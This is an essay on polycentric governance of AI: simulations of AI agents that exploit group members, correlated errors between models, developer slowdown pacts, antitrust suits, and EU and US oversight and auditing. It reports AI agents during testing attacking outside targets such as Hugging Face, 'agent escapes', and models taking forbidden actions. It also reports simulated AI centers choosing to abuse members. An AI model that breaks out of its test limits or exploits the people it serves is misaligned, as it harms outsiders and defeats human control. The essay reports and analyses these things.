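Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish *structural polycentricity*, the division of authority among several centers, from *behavioural diversity*, how differently those centers decide in comparable situations. Denmark's research funders, for example, were separate bodies but made much the same decisions. Behavioural diversity matters for exit because a member who leaves an abusive center gains little if every other center would treat her the same way.

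Diversity among centers is not good in itself, though. Two honest centers behave more alike than an honest center and one that steals from its members, but members are better off with two honest centers.

To see whether the choice of AI model affects how a center behaves, the researchers presented 1,988 of Luna's decisions about abuse to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, without revealing what Luna had done. Sol chose to abuse at least one more member in 41.8 percent of cases, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. Both chose abuse less often in groups of three to seven than in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but even in these smaller groups Luna chose it in about 21 percent of cases and Sol in about 31 percent.

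In the 440 cases where only Sol chose abuse, Sol's written explanations were mostly about the prospect of keeping or replacing members, while Luna's were mostly about the higher costs it would pay after members left. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but they match the difference between the simulations and the theory.

So two models can use the same authority differently under the same rules. The comparison does not show whether several centers run by one model tend to abuse their members at the same time, which would be better evidence of how independent those centers are. It also does not show how a population of Sol agents would develop, since Sol only judged situations that Luna agents had created.

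### When one person's departure is not enough

In the model, members leave a group one at a time. If they instead all left for good whenever the center abused any of them, the center of a group of thirty would lose about 92 by abusing anyone and could gain at most 57 by abusing all the others. Thirty people could therefore safely have one center, provided they had somewhere else to go. On the same figures, the center would be accountable in groups of up to 48.

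But members whom the center treats well have little reason to join such a walkout. Each loses about 0.63 a round in a group of thirty, including the loss from giving up control, and would lose 1 alone. They would have to trust one another to leave together and quickly form a new group. The same problem leads people to let others do the complaining, and organizations such as trade unions exist partly to overcome it.

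Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that collective exit, reputation, audits and legal penalties could keep larger groups accountable, but they do not model these mechanisms. The limit of seven already assumes that every victim notices abuse and leaves, so audits could not raise the limit just by making abuse easier to notice. They would need some further effect, such as a fine or a warning to other members.

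A court can punish abuse by the center in a group of any size. If the court reliably caught abuse, making the center repay slightly more than it took would be enough to deter it. If the court caught only one case in four, the penalty would have to be about four times the gain.

Courts matter most to people who cannot leave. The model assumes every member is equally likely to leave, but a real center may know which members are stuck, such as a farmer who cannot sell his land or a family that cannot afford to move. It can treat those who can leave well, because it might lose them, and take what it likes from the others. Competition between centers could make this worse if each pays for better treatment of those who can leave by charging the rest more.

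The freedom to leave also does nothing for people who live outside a center but are harmed by it. The Owens Valley farmers, for example, could not threaten to leave Los Angeles because they did not live there.

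## Whether a few AI developers count as independent centers

A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. Each has its own managers and decides what to build next, so on paper they are several centers of decision. But they depend on the same suppliers, their models make many of the same mistakes, and since September 2026 their leaders have been discussing in public how to slow down together. They are independent enough to adopt different policies, but probably too alike to be relied on to catch errors the others have missed.

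### Who builds the models and who supplies the builders

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. As of December 2026, the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the industry has two leading centers of decision and several followers.

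*Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates it is six to twelve months ahead of the large Chinese developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so Anthropic's estimate also roughly indicates how far open-weight models are behind its own.

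AI developers depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training. Google designs its own, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures both kinds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power and competes with it.

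The American government has the most power over these firms, because the leading developers are American and it can restrict exports of advanced chips. The Chinese government has similar power over Chinese developers. Other governments have narrower powers, such as the European Union's ability to set conditions for selling in its market. So far the American government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 officials and six companies set dates for safety controls the companies had agreed to adopt.

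### Companies that make rules for other people

Governments regulate AI developers, but developers also make rules for others. When a developer decides which requests its model will refuse, it sets a rule for everyone who uses the model, including people in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. A change to that rule can reach millions of people on the same day, and the developer doesn't have to hold a meeting first, as a city council would.

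A developer can also make large decisions without anyone's permission. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dima instead describes the measure as an extra six weeks of preparation for each new model before its main training. On either account, Anthropic acted fully as a center of decision, since it was just as free to go ahead.

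Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats the firm as a set of linked games among people and AI agents, and adapts Elinor Ostrom's design principles into rules that keep both working for the organization's goals. These rules may help a company control its own agents, but the goals are still the company's, so a well-governed developer can harm outsiders.

Even if each AI developer counts as a center, a polycentric order also needs rules that bind the centers. A company that writes rules for millions of users may be subject to few rules that it cannot change itself.

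### Shared suppliers and shared failures

Developers share suppliers and software that could make them fail together without making them think alike. An earthquake or a blockade that closed TSMC's factories would slow every American developer, but it would not cause them all to misjudge the same model. A flaw in a software component that several developers use could expose all of them to the same attack. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside components with its own. The replacements make Anthropic's security more independent, though they may have flaws that fewer people are looking for.

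Shared investors could affect decisions more directly. A shareholder in two rivals gains less than other shareholders when one company takes customers from the other, and may prefer that they compete less aggressively. But the shareholder may have little say in either company, so common ownership is a reason to look for influence but doesn't prove it.

Shared training data and shared testers are more serious obstacles to correcting mistakes. If several models learn the same falsehood from the same web pages, comparing their answers will not reveal it. If several developers hire the same firm to test for dangerous behavior, a gap in its tests gives them all the same false assurance. Few firms have the skill to do this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

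### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An influential 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan examined *algorithmic monoculture*, which arises when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They argued that each employer may do better by adopting the most accurate program for ranking job applicants, yet employers as a group may hire worse people once they all use it. If that program undervalues a good applicant, every firm makes the same mistake, whereas a firm with its own ranking might have noticed her.

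The developers sell different models, but when two models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed on average 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

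Models from the same company agreed more often, but higher accuracy raised agreement by more. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed about 60 percent of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the regression implies about 74 percent. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points. The frontier developers have the most accurate models, so their models may be among the least useful for finding one another's mistakes.

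Part of this agreement may be an artifact of the tests. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the correct one, and their agreement will count as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that better models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. These explanations probably don't account for the whole gap, which appeared in nearly every pair of models, including pairs of weak ones.

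Shared errors also affect the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The bias was often larger when both models came from the same company, but it remained when they came from different companies.

They then simulated a job market using real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. The simulation only partly supports Kleinberg and Raghavan's worry. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But they hired the best people when they used the latest models,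 which were more alike but also more accurate than average, so variety is of limited use if it comes from using worse models.

Forecasting gives a more direct measure of how many independent opinions a group of models supplies. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. If *N* forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is worth about

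*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 percent that a single copy managed alone.

Models from different companies can be just as alike as these copies of one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand such models would be worth less than 1.4.

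That calculation makes the models look more alike than they are. If two excellent forecasters both give a 70 percent chance of rain, they will make identical errors whether or not it rains, because neither can know the outcome. The useful comparison is with human forecasters on the same questions. The models may also have seen some of the answers during training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that overlapping data, similar designs and similar training from human feedback cause the correlation, but it did not test these explanations separately.

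Results on open-ended writing are even less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses to requests with no single right answer. In its best-known example, models wrote metaphors involving time, and their responses supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reexamined those responses with several methods in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and did not find the two clusters.

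Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the study's baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. After allowing for this, they still found some similarity, and they left open whether the hivemind is real. But they also found that changing the instructions reliably produced more varied responses. Some of the sameness may therefore come from how people use the models, and users could reduce it without waiting for developers to train different ones.

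Companies with similar models can still behave differently. Anthropic delayed its training run, while OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But the companies have had similar accidents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents working on a cybersecurity test attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Dima reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models took unexpected or forbidden actions during tests. Having four or five developers did not prevent this kind of failure from occurring at most of them within a few months.

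### What rivals can see of one another's work

In Polanyi's example, the helpers working on a puzzle can see each piece as soon as someone fits it. AI developers see much less of each other's work. They publish safety research, reports on the risks of their models and accounts of some accidents. But they usually withhold the weights of their best models, much of their training data and the details of their methods. They may also use a model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do.

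The developers' publications can be useful. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about the developers, says their risk reports frequently contain embarrassing and alarming information. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which companies adopt safety techniques that another company has published. This is close to Polanyi's mutual adjustment. But Amodei doesn't say how many techniques rivals have adopted, and his company, Anthropic, has an interest in believing that its example improves the industry.

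Mowshowitz adds that it would be hard to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, but he says the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Developers also have better reasons for secrecy. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. A thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Publishing a method for making a model much better at breaking into computers would likewise make people less safe. Polanyi assumed that scientists in his republic should see everything, which is a poor rule when a result can be a weapon.

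Developers could still publish more about failures without revealing how they train their models. To learn from a failure, a rival needs to know that a model cheated on a certain kind of test and roughly what conditions led to it, not the model's weights. Competition currently discourages such reports because a company that describes its failure embarrasses itself and helps its rivals. This is the same free-rider problem that states face when they try out policies, with the added risk that customers leave.

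Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's suggestion that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Fewer people could then misuse them, but the gap between what developers have and what everyone else can examine would grow, and outsiders would find fewer of the flaws that appear in ordinary use.

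### How a new center can start

Lakewood's residents could form a city with a petition and a vote, but the founder of a frontier AI developer needs scarce chips, skilled researchers and a lot of money. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest in history. A new company can start with less, but it has to compete for chips and staff with companies that can raise that much.

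Open weights make it much cheaper to start a smaller center. A university or a government department can download a model, run it on its own computers and train it further for its own purposes. The original developer cannot then cut off access or change the model without warning. This independence is valuable to a small country that does not want to rely on a foreign company.

But a group that adapts someone else's model inherits many of its faults. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they shared an architecture. A leaderboard with hundreds of open models may therefore contain far fewer independent ones. The groups that adapt these models also depend on a few companies to keep releasing better ones, and the companies may stop.

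Open models are still valuable for finding errors. Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of architecture only for models on the leaderboard of open models, because developers of closed models often do not disclose architectural details. So even an open model a year behind the frontier can help outsiders study why models fail.

### Who can leave a developer

A person who dislikes ChatGPT can cancel and subscribe to Claude, Gemini or Grok instead. But a business that has built its software around one model has to retest that software before switching, and the longer this takes, the weaker its threat to leave.

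Switching also helps less if the alternatives behave alike. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. Similarly, a person misjudged by one model may gain little from a second opinion from another.

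Skilled employees are hard to replace, so they can put more pressure on a developer than most customers can. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz generally likes this approach but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit may cite the practice whether or not it influenced them.

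Employees can leave and also explain what they think is wrong. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making advanced AI safe, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). As Hirschman would have expected, his reasons were more informative than his departure alone. Anthropic hired him, so he could also take his experience there.

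Hugging Face, like the Owens Valley farmers, was an outsider, and could not have protected itself from OpenAI's agents by canceling a subscription.

### Agreeing to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was itself a warning.

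On September 12 Amodei went further and argued that developers must slow the pace of improvement in their models' capabilities. He worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

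Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that an agreement between developers is meant to solve. Suppose two developers can each spend three more months testing a model. If both do, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one does, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Each is better off skipping the extra tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and gain 1 instead of 3. Both do better if they agree to test and each can check that the other is doing so. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly argues that developers who work together can avoid a race to the bottom.

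Anthropic's delay suggests that the pressure is strong but not absolute, since the company slowed down alone. It gave up some weeks in an industry where, as Dima notes, the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But it had just raised a huge sum, and a poorer company might not have been able to afford the delay. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, and its six-week delay was much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

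A few developers can reach an agreement more easily than many. Polanyi himself thought planning was usually the more efficient way to order a small number of units, and a few chief executives can settle a great deal in one meeting. But an agreement among so few is also more dangerous, because if the leading companies all accept the same mistaken idea of what is safe, there may be no other developer advanced enough to show them they are wrong.

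Some critics think the companies should not make the agreement at all. On September 18, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the customers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but argue that antitrust law forbids rivals to do so together and that competition is what makes each company answer for its own conduct. Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. It therefore proves little about what the companies have agreed to do.

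Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slower development. A limit on speed can protect whoever is ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a similar complaint from *China Daily*, which called the proposal a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guests. *China Daily* is a Chinese state outlet and Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips, so the newspaper is hardly neutral, but it is right that those excluded from a group seldom like its rules.

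Rivalry between AI developers can expose mistakes, because a company has reason to point out flaws in a competitor's model. But rivalry also gives a company reason to hide its own mistakes, and cooperation can reveal some of them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found.

How an agreement among developers affects error correction depends largely on what they agree about. If they agree only to wait a certain time before training a larger model, each can use the time differently and they can compare results. If they agree to use the same tests, they will all miss whatever those tests miss. Amodei's second step combines common standards with limits on speed. Minimum standards would do little harm if each developer also had to run tests it chose itself, but a single approved method would remove some of the remaining variety.

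*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows how an agreement could help developers learn from failures. When one developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, the others pause too. A developer that pauses alone falls behind its competitors by admitting a problem, so it has a reason not to test too thoroughly. It loses much less if everyone pauses. The proposal has four versions, ranging from voluntary to legally required. In one, a single auditor tests every participant's models, which would be simpler to run but would make all the developers depend on that auditor's judgment.

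Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, though he argues in an earlier article that policymakers already have the means to permit cooperation on safety. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies don't need to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, a published agreement would be safer than a private one because outsiders could see whether it limits dangerous work or merely protects the companies from competition.

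### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Many people who worry about AI would see no reason to want more centers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, each extra company that can build such a model is another place where it might be stolen or carelessly released. Governments can watch five companies more closely than fifty. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

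This is a strong argument, because having many centers is least useful when a single mistake can do permanent harm to everyone. If each developer independently ran the same 1 percent risk as each of the fifty governments in the earlier example, having five developers instead of fifty would cut the chance of at least one such mistake from 39 percent to about 5 percent.

The numbers hold only if each developer is equally careful in both cases. Five companies in a desperate race, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, would be about as dangerous as fifty careful ones. So reducing the number of developers helps only if the remaining ones do not take much larger risks, which is one reason to want them to agree on a slower pace.

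Containment may also be temporary. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, a capability that only two or three companies have today may be much more widely available next year. A year's delay is still worthwhile if people use it to prepare defenses. Chip restrictions may lengthen the delay, though they also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

A small group of developers could also misuse its position. When fewer companies control the strongest models, the public depends more on their good intentions and has fewer alternatives if those intentions change. The case for containment does not address this danger, which comes from the companies expected to carry out the containment.

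But the argument for having few developers doesn't apply to critics. If fifty organizations can each train a dangerous model, any one of them could cause a disaster. Letting fifty organizations examine such a model under secure conditions and publish their objections creates much less risk, and they may find mistakes that its developer missed. Keeping the number of developers small therefore makes sense for the most dangerous capabilities, provided that many people outside those companies can inspect their work and have some power to stop it.

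## Overlapping public authority over AI

By December 2026, a European regulator, several American states, and the rival governments of the United States and China all claimed some authority over the most advanced AI. These authorities add variety that more developers would not, because the European regulator, for example, sells no product and has no reason to hide a model's faults from competitors. But most of them learn about a model's failures from the company that built it, and only some can compel that company to act.

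### Who can act without permission

| Authority | Main powers | Needs the companies' consent? | Who else can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales in the EU, impose fines | No | EU courts, but no other government |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Require safety plans and incident reports, seek fines | No | Congress and the courts |
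| US president | Restrict chip exports, challenge state laws in court, withhold some grants | No | Congress and the courts |
| US Congress | Pass binding rules, override state laws | No | The president, by veto, and the courts |
| White House accord | Record companies' promises | Yes | Any company can ignore its own promises |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange warnings and testing methods | Does not bind companies | Either government |

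The European Union has the widest legal powers. Its AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks, and requires developers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft procedures that would let the office request a model's weights and access to the computers that run it.

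These powers matter because voluntary access can be slow. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. A company that blocks an evaluation now risks a fine for that alone, of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could owe up to $1.5 billion.

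So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. In November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' break-ins over the summer. On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within the month. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

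The break-ins happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts some research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one it was still testing. The EU also cannot stop a company from training a model in the United States, though it can keep that model out of the European market.

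California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. Like New York's law, it does not need the companies' agreement. But its largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is very small for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars. Congress can also override both laws. In Vincent Ostrom's terms, the states are independent of the president, but they keep their powers in this area only as long as Congress lets them.

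A president who dislikes a state's law has to persuade the state or go to court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

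But federal pressure can work without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI developers. Every voting member of a state House committee had supported the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, despite having defied the White House.

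The federal government has asked less of the companies. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Officials and the companies have since set dates that will make a broken promise easier to notice, but nobody can enforce the promises in court.

The US–China dialogue is weaker still. The two governments agreed to it in September, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected it to meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says the dialogue's aims include sharing good ways to test advanced models and alerting each other to serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in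 military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A warning channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not make either country slow down, and neither would face a set penalty for failing to send a warning.

Public authorities also need to be independent of the companies they regulate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. According to The New York Times, Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and it later put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The episode shows why several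 bodies need the power to investigate, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the case. Members of Congress from both parties are now examining how Commerce controls chip exports.

### State laws as experiments

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which echoes Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. But state laws on frontier developers make poor experiments, because the laws are similar and their effects cross state lines.

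California's law and Utah's failed bill both cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and put the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue of roughly $500 million or more. Both require a public safety plan, protect whistleblowers and give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Utah's bill would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that have a million monthly users and that children could be expected to use.

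States differ more in which problems they take on. Illinois has banned companies from offering AI therapy since August 2025. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but in May 2026 replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's AI company and the Justice Department.

The Illinois ban is a reasonable experiment. Most of its effects fall on people in Illinois, so researchers could compare mental health care there with care in a similar state. But the comparison would be less clear because people in Illinois can still confide in a general chatbot.

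A frontier developer, by contrast, usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. A safety plan it writes for California affects people in Nevada too, so comparing the two states will not show whether the plan made anyone safer. The disasters these laws are meant to prevent are also too rare for counting them to show whether the laws work.

Researchers could compare how well each law reveals problems. From 2027 a developer may have to report the same failure to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. New York's rule is probably better if the faster report contains enough detail to warn others, but California's may be better if that report contains only the fact that something went wrong. Because both reports would concern the same event, this comparison would be cleaner than most studies of state policy can make.

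But California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, so outsiders could not make the comparison. Fiefia co-chairs a useful national task force where younger state lawmakers exchange ideas about AI policy, but the task force cannot require a state to hand over its reports.

### Whether Congress should override the states

*Pre-emption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants a national standard. He points to states that require online services to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Such requirements are costly to follow, especially for small companies that cannot pay lawyers to help them comply with the laws of fifty states.

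His association estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. So more than nine-tenths of the estimated benefit depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131, and most companies have to follow only a few of those.

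The argument against a patchwork of state laws is weakest for frontier developers. There are few of them, they are rich, and the state laws aimed at them have similar requirements. A developer that has written a safety plan for California can probably reuse most of it in New York. Companies that run ordinary websites and chatbots have a stronger case against the patchwork.

Congress has so far refused to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year version that two House members put forward in June 2026. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze that began before New York's law took effect could also have prevented any comparison of that law with California's.

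The same two members followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

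Such a *floor* would keep much of the variety while protecting people in states with no law of their own. States could test stricter rules but not looser ones, which is a reasonable sacrifice when a failure can harm people elsewhere. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. A 72-hour reporting deadline may protect people less than a 15-day one if it leads companies to send hurried, useless reports.

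A federal law could fix the worst problem with the patchwork of state rules without ending the states' experiments. It could define an incident, provide one reporting form, and let every state's regulator see the reports, while still letting states require more. This is close to Dorf and Sabel's scheme for pooling local results.

### Who checks what the companies say

A law that requires a safety report accomplishes little if nobody can tell whether the report is true. Governments could have reports checked by private auditors, evaluators who work inside the companies, or public institutes, but each can fail if the developer controls the reviewers' funding, access or right to publish.

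| Kind of check | Who usually pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | The developer | The developer, unless the law requires an audit | Depends on the contract or license |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's funders, or the developer | The developer | Often the evaluator, after the developer's review |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, unless the law compels it | The government, within its agreement with the developer |
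| Incident report | The developer | The developer decides what to look for | The agency that receives it, if the law allows |

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private firms to regulate AI. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and every company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can revoke the license of any regulator that misses the target. This would produce a wider variety of methods than a single agency with one approved test. A related bill introduced in California in 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits once certified.

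The example of self-driving cars works because accidents are common enough to count. A government cannot wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which private regulator was too lenient. It would have to judge the regulators by how they work, which requires much of the government expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

Competition among auditors can also reward leniency. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a particular flaw. A developer that can try all five and use the most favorable result has a 67 percent chance of passing despite the flaw. If the government instead assigns two of the auditors and requires both to approve, the chance falls to 4 percent. Having several auditors therefore helps only if the developer cannot pick the most favorable one.

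An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more truthful. Factories there hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories, some of which were chosen at random for a new arrangement. Their auditors were assigned randomly and paid from a central fund, and some of the auditors' readings were rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model.

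Utah lawmakers are considering this problem. Keith reports that Fiefia is concerned about companies picking and paying their own auditors, and that Schruers replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Both points are right. Schruers suggests using established international standards, which would make audits easier to compare but would also lead them to miss the same problems.

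*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary program in Singapore that matches companies with outside testers for specific problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Strong demand led the government to start accrediting testers as well. This increases the supply of competent auditors, but a company with something to hide can choose not to take part.

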